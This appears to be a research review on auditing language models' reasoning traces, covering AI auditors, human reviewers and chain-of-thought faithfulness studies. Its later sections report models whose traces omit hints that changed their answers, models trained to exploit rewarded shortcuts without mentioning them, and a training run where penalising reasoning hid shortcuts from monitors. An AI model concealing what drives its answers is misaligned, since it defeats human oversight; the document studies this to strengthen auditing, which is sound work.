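Models switched from right to wrong answers more often on harder reasoning tasks, at a rate of 30.1% on causal tasks and 2.1% on mathematics. This pattern is called the "complexity-vulnerability tradeoff."

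The term "iatrogenic critique" comes from medicine, where "iatrogenic" describes harm caused by treatment. On causal questions, the share of correct answers that GPT-3.5 abandoned was 14.8 percentage points higher when the auditor's tone was authoritative rather than polite, and the model corrected no more of its errors. For Llama and Claude, the extra corrections and extra mistakes roughly cancelled out. On mathematics, the authoritative auditor did better than the polite one with every model.

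The auditors sometimes differed in more than tone. In one example, Claude had correctly calculated $9,500, and the polite auditor suggested that the user's hint of $11,403 might mean they had missed a setup fee. Claude then added the fee, which was not in the problem. Chang and Geng blame the accommodating tone, but the auditor had also introduced the false idea of a fee.

When the auditor detected an error on a causal question, the model still failed to correct it about half the time. Audit findings may therefore be more useful as reasons to reject or escalate an answer than as instructions to the model. No audit caught the errors in another 51 causal cases. Their traces were orderly and consistent but led to wrong conclusions, so an auditor that checks only for consistency would find little to object to.

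### Dividing a trace among many auditors

An organisation can also use several auditors and count their votes. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, describe a system for doing this without a central authority:

1. A language model splits the trace into segments at five levels, from the overall goal down to single calculations, and records how they depend on one another.
2. The system sends calculations to computer programs, simpler judgments to language models and difficult ones to people. Each auditor sees only its own segments, which makes it harder to copy the provider's full trace.
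3. Auditors submit their votes in encrypted form and reveal them only after everyone has committed, so nobody can copy an earlier vote.
4. A segment passes if enough of its auditors approve it. The trace passes if the weighted total of passed segments reaches a threshold.

Auditors earn money for correct votes and risk a penalty for wrong ones. Huang and colleagues state that the system guarantees correct audits even when up to 30% of participants are malicious. The theorem lets the operator keep the chance of a failed audit below a chosen limit if the expected vote exceeds the threshold by a large enough margin, but it does not set the 30% figure.

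The proof allows only human auditors to be malicious. The worked example assumes that 10% of them are, and that honest people vote wrongly 30% of the time, language models 5% and computer programs never. In the researchers' own test on 200 labelled traces, language models working alone were wrong between 32% and 48% of the time. The full TRUST system was right 72.4% of the time with no dishonest votes and 63.4% when the researchers reversed 20% of votes. Simple majority voting was somewhat less accurate, at 68.7% and 61.4% respectively. TRUST's results were far from the near-certainty in the worked example.

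### When honest auditors make the same mistake

The proof also treats every vote as independent. If three honest auditors each miss 30% of faults and their errors are independent, all three miss a given fault with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, and a majority misses it with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. If their errors are fully shared, all three miss the same 30%, so the second and third auditors catch no additional faults.

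| Rule for flagging a fault | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if correlation is 0.39 | Missed if errors are fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one auditor flags it | 2.7% | 13% | 30% |
| At least two flag it | 21.6% | 25% | 30% |

The middle column assumes that the auditors behave identically on 39% of faults and independently on the rest. The figure comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This resembles checking a single reasoning step. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For k judges with average correlation r, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

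k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The nine models are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

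The correct labels were the majority views of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Still, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge. Using each vendor's stronger version did not remove the correlation.

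Secret votes and penalties are meant to stop copying and cheating, so they can't correct a mistake that most of the auditors share. They could even make matters worse, because a live audit has no answer key. If the operator treats the majority verdict as correct, the system will penalise the one auditor who noticed the fault.

Huang and colleagues propose planting segments with known errors to expose auditors who approve everything. An organisation could choose its auditors the same way, by planting errors in traces from the model it wants to audit and recording which ones each candidate misses. Two auditors that each catch 70% of the errors are worth paying for if they miss different ones. If they miss the same ones, the money is better spent on a check that does not depend on a language model's judgment, such as running the calculation or opening the cited source.

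## Do people judge answers better when they can read the trace?

Reading a model's reasoning tends to make people accept more of its answers, but there is little evidence that it helps them catch the wrong ones. The best-supported way to help a reviewer is to show the sources behind an answer and leave out the model's verdict. Plain numbered steps also did well in a small test. Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and the one trial with specialists in their own field is hard to interpret.

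### Wrong answers get through with or without the trace

Palod and colleagues ran the most direct test. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but probably could not solve problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict. The participants were in five groups of 25, and each group saw different material beside the answer.

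| Shown with the answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.9% | 46.7% |
| Raw trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 44.8% |
| Trace summary | 56.2% | 64.6% | 47.8% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 58.3% | 75.0% | 41.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53.1% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Half the answers were wrong, so accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers caught. For the raw trace, that gives 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8. Using other figures in the paper gives slightly different shares of 45.8% with the answer alone, 46.0% with the trace and 53.1% with arguments on both sides.

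In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but at most about 2 points more of the wrong ones. False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was also lower with the trace (41.9%) than without it (47.3%). These figures do not fit well with the paper's conclusion that reading a trace makes people more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, without helping them judge it. If the trace had merely made people more agreeable, acceptance of wrong answers should have risen about as much as acceptance of right ones.

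The groups are too small to settle the question. Each made about 200 judgments, half of them on wrong answers. If every judgment were independent, a rough 95% interval for the trace's effect on accuracy would run from 3 points worse to 16 points better. For the effect of two-sided arguments on catching wrong answers, it would run from 7 points worse to 20 points better. The increase in right answers accepted is harder to attribute to chance, but it is still uncertain because one person's eight judgments are not really independent.

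Readers missed more than half of the wrong answers both with the trace and without it. They rated the trace unhelpful in 43.5% of cases, and the published figures imply that about 56% of the answers in those cases were wrong, compared with 45% when they found the trace helpful. An auditor who finds a trace unhelpful therefore has a weak reason to suspect the answer, but finding it helpful is no reason to check the answer less carefully. When readers found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right only 56% of the time.

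### Readers who can work out the answer themselves

Whether a justification helps depends on how well the reader could have judged the answer without it. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, built a measure around this idea, which they call balanced verifiability. It covers the reasoning or explanation that a user sees, not a hidden trace. A rater first judges each answer without the justification, and the researchers sort the cases into four groups:

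- the answer is right, and the rater judged it correctly without the justification
- the answer is right, but the rater rejected it
- the answer is wrong, and the rater judged it correctly without the justification
- the answer is wrong, but the rater accepted it

They then calculate how often raters who see the justification reach the correct verdict in each group. Balanced verifiability is the plain average of the four rates:

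v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

If a model is right 90% of the time and a rater accepts every answer, the rater's accuracy is 90%. But the four rates are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so v is 0.5, the same as guessing. A score of 1 means that raters with the justification always reach the correct verdict.

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on 40 competition-style mathematics problems, half with wrong answers. Each student judged eight answers alone and eight with a justification. Accuracy was 83.6% without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is four judgments out of 152, which shows no clear harm and no sign of a benefit. The students had passed a placement test and could probably solve many of the problems themselves.

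When three small language models had to do the same task without reasoning first, their accuracy rose from 55.0% to 84.8% with the justification. Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern in people. Among readers who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy rose from 46.7% with the answer alone to 58.9% with the trace. Among those who said they already knew the answer, it fell from 80.0% to 63.6%, although this group made few of the judgments. Reviewers who can solve a problem should therefore do so before they open the trace.

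### Do better models justify their mistakes more convincingly?

Zhu and colleagues also compared seven models on five sets of questions. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest balanced verifiability, and the gap came mainly from wrong answers. The researchers saw a similar change in one model, Tulu 3.1-8B, during training. When raters saw no justification, they accepted some of its wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Seeing the model's justifications led raters to reject 71.7% of these answers before it was trained on preferences between pairs of responses, and 60.2% afterwards. The researchers suggest that this training made all the model's responses more fluent and removed cues that something was wrong.

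The raters in this part of the study were language models, not people. They had agreed only moderately with the students, with a kappa of about 0.5 when both saw the justifications. Question difficulty also weakens the comparison between models. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining mistakes are on harder questions, where any rater would find errors harder to see. Balanced verifiability accounts for difficulty only by splitting the cases into two groups, according to whether the rater succeeded without the justification. Both more persuasive writing and harder questions may therefore explain part of the gap.

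### The errors that readers miss

People miss some errors more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short story, along with a model's reasoning and verdict, and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

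| Planted error | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Omission of a premise or step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

The first row is the false-alarm rate. Omissions were much harder to notice than the other errors, and they were also the most common fault in the reasoning that six models generated without planted errors. Some readers may have thought the missing premise was too obvious to state. That is sometimes reasonable in moral questions, so the 39.4% may understate how well people notice gaps that matter.

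Readers who missed an error trusted the model about as much as readers of error-free reasoning did, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 out of 7. Readers who noticed the error gave the model an average of 1.99. An organisation can therefore learn little from reviewers' stated trust about whether they have checked the reasoning.

Readers were also less likely to report an error when the text contained phrases such as "without doubt" (40.5%) than when the wording was neutral (47.0%). These averages are too low to cover only the flawed reasoning, so they appear to include the clean cases. Part of the drop could therefore be a fall in false alarms. Park and colleagues report that the effect was largest for omissions.

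Language models also had trouble with omissions. When asked a general question about errors, a model caught 31% of them. A prompt that described the types of error raised this to 79%, with false alarms at 20%. A prompt that asked specifically about omissions caught 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. A checklist that includes "what is missing?" might help human reviewers in the same way, but Park and colleagues did not test one on people.

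Agents cause similar problems on a larger scale. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, one task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six of them, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the correct answer. The information was in the record of the agent's work, but participants found that record long and repetitive.

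In the second study, people who accepted a wrong result often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price, so a reviewer who approves the plan has not yet checked the result.

### What happened when radiologists read the reasoning

Specialists might do better, since they can compare each step with what they know. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis. The reasoning was about 190 words long, much shorter than many raw traces.

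Radiologists who read the AI's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, but that figure combines the value of the advice with the value of the explanation. The comparison with radiologists who saw only the AI's diagnosis is more relevant to an auditor. Those who read the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than that group, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 14.2.

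Even this comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The researchers tried to correct for this by keeping only the cases in which the advice was equally right or wrong in all formats, and they then found no significant benefit from the reasoning. They note that this also removed cases in which AI support made the most difference.

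The data on wrong advice give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time when they saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation. When they saw a ranked list of five diagnoses, they followed a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases. These rates are rough because they come from only four to seven cases per format. They suggest that seeing the reasoning did not harm radiologists' judgment, but that seeing a ranked list might have.

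Radiologists could also look at the scan. A loan officer or lawyer can make a similar check only if they have the original documents, so the results may not apply to reviewers who see only the model's account of a case.

### Steps, plans and flowcharts

Since people miss so much, researchers have tried to make reasoning easier to read. Lim and colleagues compared six formats for the same GPT-5 answers in a study of 50 people recruited in university classes. The final answers were always right, but some versions contained a planted error.

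| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms | Planted error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Steps from the majority of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

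Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and decompositions but are better at checking plain steps. The preference is slight, a difference between 13 people (26%) and 11 (22%) out of 50. People located errors much better in plain steps than in plans or templates, but only slightly better than in a series of smaller problems. The false-alarm rates are the least certain figures in the table, because each person looked for errors in only one problem, shown in all six formats. The lowest and highest rates would result from 2 false alarms in 26 judgments and 5 in 24.

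The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers planted factual errors in only two of the formats. The reasoning averaged fewer than four steps, whereas a raw trace can run to many pages, so the good result for plain steps does not show that people can find an error in a raw trace.

Other designs break reasoning into pieces that a reader can check separately. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had models state the goal, premises and result of each step and link it to the steps it relies on. A reader can click on a step to see what it depends on and correct it without discarding the steps before it. Users rated this format more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning. But in the experiment by Lim and colleagues, the format most people picked as best for locating errors also had the most false alarms, so such ratings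 are poor evidence of accuracy. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) offers stronger support for interactive designs, because people in a controlled study checked reasoning faster and more accurately with three interactive formats than with ordinary text.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had a less encouraging result with agents. In their second study, people caught 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a short account linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, which may explain some of the gap. Participants particularly liked seeing the agent's assumptions, such as that a family would bring no guests.

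For the third study, the researchers built the list into a full interface with links to the relevant parts of the record. Participants who caught a wrong result took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that both of these were on results that were right, and that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either interface. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The researchers suspect this was because of the green ticks, which appeared beside a requirement whenever the agent's record stated that it had been met, even if it had not.

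Zhu and colleagues' experiments with model raters suggest why changing a justification's format often isn't enough. Rewriting justifications as numbered steps or in formal or simpler language had small, inconsistent effects, and made judgments worse on school mathematics. Adding information from outside the original response helped. For mathematics, the added information showed where other attempts at the same problem disagreed. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones.

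### Showing sources without a verdict

People can also use outside information directly. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied online workers who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a judgment with a confidence score. Different groups saw different parts of this output.

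The most informative results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. The assistant was right about 60% of the time on these, and unaided people about 69%. Search results with selected quotations raised people's accuracy to 73.3%, a statistically significant improvement. When the assistant's hidden judgment was right, people with this help were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without it. When the assistant was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%. The second difference could be due to chance, but the sources did no measurable harm in these cases.

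People who saw the assistant's reasoning and judgments along with the quotations did better when the assistant was right, scoring about 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. The two effects roughly cancelled out. This matters for trace audits because the quotations came from the same record as the reasoning, so a reviewer can use the sources a model found without first reading what it concluded from them.

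The researchers repeated the experiment after the workers had gained practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and showing the full output, with judgments and confidence scores, now lowered accuracy. An organisation would need to retest its review screen as its staff become more skilled.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found similar results with 162 members of the public, who checked facts that a model had extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a model's explanation of the answer.

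| Shown with the answer | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column is calculated from acceptance and overall accuracy, assuming exactly 30% of answers were wrong. Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, because most answers were right and people who read the explanation accepted nearly all of those.

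These were post-hoc explanations, and the researchers had instructed the model to justify the answer it was given. They also told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, which probably made the explanations more persuasive. A raw trace might have less effect. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, people were somewhat more accurate with the whole text than with the paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. A reviewer of a complex answer should be able to open the full source.

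### Arguments for and against

Sometimes readers have no source to open, as with the exam problems. For such cases, Palod and colleagues recommend giving readers arguments for and against the answer. In their experiment, readers who saw both caught the highest share of wrong answers. They compare this to peer review, in which referees list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor decides. The arguments are post-hoc explanations, so they can help readers review the answer but are not part of the trace.

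Other experiments give the idea less support. Jain and colleagues showed some workers two full outputs from the assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These workers did no better than people without help, and significantly worse than people who saw only the sources. They did no worse than usual when the assistant's own judgment was wrong, but no better when it was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that they may have ignored the arguments.

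*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design in which GPT-5-mini gave its two most likely answers to a question, with a short explanation of each, and people then chose one or wrote their own. On questions where the model had low confidence, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model had been right, but only 5.3 points, and not statistically significant, where it had been wrong. People had mostly learned to adopt the model's correct answers, which does little to help an auditor catch its wrong ones.

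The same researchers had more success on some tasks when they split a question into parts and asked people only about the parts on which the model was unsure. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long documents, although there were at most 30 such questions. It did not rise when the task was to detect deception. The researchers think this was because the parts covered what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. A reviewer who sees only selected parts of a trace can miss a fault in the same way if none of those parts is relevant to the question the audit is meant to answer.

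## Does the trace show how the model reached its answer?

A trace may not show the process that produced the answer, which matters because reviewers tend to accept an answer when the process behind it looks reasonable. Researchers test this by changing the question or the trace and checking whether the answer changes. They have found that traces often omit a factor that changed the answer, and that some answers hardly depend on the written steps. How often each happens varies so much with the model, the factor and the method of counting that no single figure describes how faithful traces are.

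### Planting a hint

The most common test compares two runs of the same question. The researcher records the model's answer, then asks again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the answer changes to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions it. The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = changed answers whose traces mention the hint / all changed answers

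Most papers call this figure "faithfulness", although a faithful trace would have to report every other important cause as well.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they attributed answers to authority figures, or arranged worked examples so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but the traces never mentioned these features.

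In April 2025, Anthropic published results for two models trained to reason. When a hint in the prompt had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. For more troubling hints, such as one that said the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and then gave the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the hint were much longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

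If a model changes its answer when given a hint and the trace doesn't mention the hint, that is strong evidence that the trace is incomplete, provided the change wasn't due to chance. Models sometimes switch answers when anything in the prompt changes, so careful researchers also count switches to options that the hint didn't suggest. The test doesn't measure how often traces omit something in ordinary use, where nobody has planted a hint. A trace that mentions the hint could still be misleading about the rest of the model's reasoning.

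### Twelve open-weight models and two ways of counting

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Five worded hints changed 10,276 answers, and 69.7% of the traces for those answers disclosed the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size did not reliably predict the rate, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

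| Hint | Content | Disclosed, according to one LLM judge | Disclosed, according to keywords and then three LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
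| Unethical | The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The last two columns describe the same traces. The single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether each trace relied on the hint to reach the answer. The other method first searched for telltale phrases, counted any match as disclosure, and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of judges. If a trace begins "The professor says B, but let me work it out" and never mentions the professor again, the keyword search counts it as a disclosure, while a judge may not.

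Young compared three classifiers on these traces in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026). The choice of classifier changed the overall rate by 12.9 percentage points and altered the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the keyword method (98.9%) and seventh by the single judge (68.3%). On sycophancy hints, agreement between classifiers (kappa) was as low as 0.06, barely better than chance. Young did not have people label the traces, so it is unclear which method is more accurate. Young recommends running at least two classifiers and publishing the range.

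Disclosure rates are hard to compare between studies. DeepSeek-R1's traces disclosed the hint 74.8% of the time in Young's experiment and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the newer experiment used more explicit hints and a judge with a broader definition of disclosure, and that the model may have changed since the earlier test. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that traces have become more complete.

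Disclosure also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An auditor who has measured how often a model discloses one kind of influence can't assume a similar rate for another.

### Hints that appear in the trace but not in the answer

The visible answer leaves out much more than the trace does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the traces and visible answers of 10,506 responses for words connected with the hint. In each of these responses, the model had chosen the wrong option that the hint favoured.

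| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

An auditor who read only the answers would find signs of the hint in about a third of these cases, compared with 88% for one who also read the traces. The gap varies by model. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a keyword, although 93.0% of its traces did. For Qwen3.5-27B, only 19.6% of cases had a keyword in the trace but not in the answer.

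The 88% may be too high because the keyword list included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in a long trace for unrelated reasons, though Young describes keyword matching as conservative because it misses paraphrases. A short answer also has less room to mention anything. Neither point is likely to explain a gap as wide as GPT-OSS-120B's, so an auditor who wants to know what influenced a model should read the trace if possible.

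Asking the model afterwards how it reached its answer is a poor substitute. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted short pieces of reasoning into the traces of three models, which reliably changed the answers. They then asked the models to explain the changes. For the most extreme insertions, the models didn't mention the inserted reasoning more than 90% of the time and gave unrelated reasons instead.

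### A sound argument that omits the deciding fact

In the invented lending example, the first applicant's trace gave a correct argument for refusal, but the refusal depended on a postcode. Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie produced real traces with this fault in *Correct but Incomplete*. They tested six small open-weight models on science, arithmetic and yes-or-no questions, adding the correct answer to each question as if it were the user's guess. They then examined 180 cases, 30 for each model, in which the model was wrong without the guess and right with it.

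Depending on the model, 90% to 100% of the traces omitted the guess. The published percentages work out to 173 of the 180 traces across all six models, and 87 of those 173 still contained a valid derivation of the answer. Checking the logic of those 87 would not have revealed the omission.

Richards and colleagues present this as proof that such traces exist and make no claim about how common they are in ordinary use. Only one of the researchers labelled the traces. The experiment also had no control with irrelevant added text, so some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the guess. This is a particular risk with yes-or-no questions, because a model that changes a wrong answer will usually switch to the right one.

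An auditor who only needs to decide whether to accept an answer can rely on the 87 valid derivations, because each one supports its answer. But the omission would mislead an auditor who takes them as evidence that the model can handle similar questions, because the model got each of these questions wrong without the guess.

### Editing the trace

Hint tests change the question. Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, left the question alone and edited the traces of Claude models in several ways:

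- They cut the trace short. If the model still gives the same answer, it did not need the missing steps.
- They inserted a mistake. If the answer changes to match the mistake, the text had a causal effect. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have corrected the mistake without showing this.
- They paraphrased the trace. If the answer changes although the meaning has not, the wording was affecting the model in a way that a reader would not see.

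Nwadike and colleagues regard a trace as weak evidence about the underlying computation when edits of this kind don't change the answer, and as better evidence when targeted edits reliably do. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that shortening a trace tests whether the model needs the steps, whereas inserting a mistake tests whether the steps constrain what the model does next. For example, a model could solve a simple sum without any working and still follow a wrong figure if the working contains one.

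In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini inserted four types of error into traces from eleven OpenAI and Anthropic models on 30 problems. Each model had to give the answer the altered reasoning led to and, separately, the answer it would reach from scratch. The overall faithfulness score was 56.1%. The newest models scored 67–69% and the smallest 35–42%.

The difference may partly reflect capability, because a more capable model is also better at following altered reasoning when told to. Researchers raised a similar doubt about the original tests, in which Lanham and colleagues reported that larger models were often less faithful. According to *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), a later replication corrected for models' preferences for particular answer letters, and the small models then looked much more faithful. The corrected measure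 also tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74), so it may have been measuring capability. The 2026 paper itself reports that larger models follow their written steps more.

Saffarini also asked models whether an altered trace contained an error. They reported one only 4.1% of the time when the prompt included a hint, and 1.5% of the time without it. This is hard to reconcile with the results on Hard2Verify, where GPT-5 caught most of the incorrect steps in much harder mathematics. The form of the question may explain the difference. Saffarini found that apparent detection rose above 95% when traces followed a fixed "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3" template, because the task had become text matching.

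A more basic problem is that many test solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24", which a model can copy. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, worked solutions to school mathematics problems with errors introduced into the last third of each one. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed the answer line and kept all the reasoning, the errors lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The model had mostly been copying the answer line, but a researcher who saw only the first result might have concluded that the last steps of the reasoning were the most important.

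Garcia then left the reasoning correct and changed only the answer line, making it wrong. Models with about 7 billion parameters got almost none of these problems right. Larger models gave the wrong answer from that line less often. Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B about 1% of the time. Garcia recommends checking that the model can't answer from the question alone, noting where the trace states its answer, and testing errors at every position in the trace.

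These models were reading finished solutions, so the experiment shows how they use a trace, not how they generate one. The evidence on generation conflicts. Garcia found that models had settled on an answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models often kept reasoning long after the answer was fixed. The studies used different methods, and how often models settle early probably varies with the task.

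### Depending on the steps without disclosing the cause

A trace could pass every editing test and still omit a planted hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes it possible to see why. In its framework, information in a faithful trace passes from the prompt P through the written reasoning C to the answer A. The trace is sufficient if

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the prompt adds to what the trace already reveals about the answer. If it is close to zero, someone who has the trace learns almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt. The framework also requires necessity, meaning that the model used the trace instead of answering directly from the prompt.

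Suppose a hint points to option B. The model writes a page of plausible reasons for B, then answers B because of them. The trace is sufficient for the answer, and the model needed it, so the answer would change if an auditor corrupted the reasons. But the trace never mentions the hint that led the model to those reasons, and only a hint test would reveal this.

### Asking the question both ways

An auditor can also ask two questions that can't have the same answer and compare the reasons, which requires neither a hint nor access to the inside of the trace. Suppose a model answers no to both "Is the Rhine longer than the Loire?" and "Is the Loire longer than the Rhine?" The Loire is about 1,010 km long. For the first question, the model counts only the 865 km or so of the Rhine that lie in Germany. For the second, it uses the Rhine's full length of about 1,230 km. Either trace might pass a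 quick review alone, but comparing them shows that the model changed its measure of length between questions, perhaps because something else was pushing it towards "no". Richards and colleagues cite research by Arcuschin and colleagues in which traces justified contradictory answers.

The method suits outside auditors because they can run it on ordinary questions without knowing the right answers. A single pair of contradictory answers proves that at least one is wrong, but the cause might be a random error in recalling a fact. The auditor needs repeated runs and many question pairs to show a systematic tendency. Consistent answers are weak evidence of faithfulness, since a model can get both questions right and still give reasons that played no part in producing its answers.

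### How training changes what traces disclose

Anthropic tested whether training Claude to use its reasoning more would also make its traces more complete. It trained the model on difficult mathematics and coding problems, with rewards for correct results. Disclosure of hints at first rose by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, relative to the starting rates. The disclosure rates then levelled off at 28% and 20%, and further training didn't help. Nwadike and colleagues cite other methods that reward a model when its important steps influence the answer, with gains on school mathematics. Those methods make the answer depend more on the steps, but as the hint to option B shows, this does not guarantee disclosure.

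Training can also teach a model to use a shortcut that rarely appears in its traces. In another Anthropic experiment, models earned rewards for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. They learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings the hint appeared in their traces less than 2% of the time. One example is a medical question about which of four things increases the risk of cancer, with a hint in favour of fish. The trace contains a long argument for fish but no mention of the hint.

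In these experiments, the reward depended on the answer. Training pressure on the reasoning itself can make the problem worse, as Google reported in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

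| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Language about shortcuts in the traces | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

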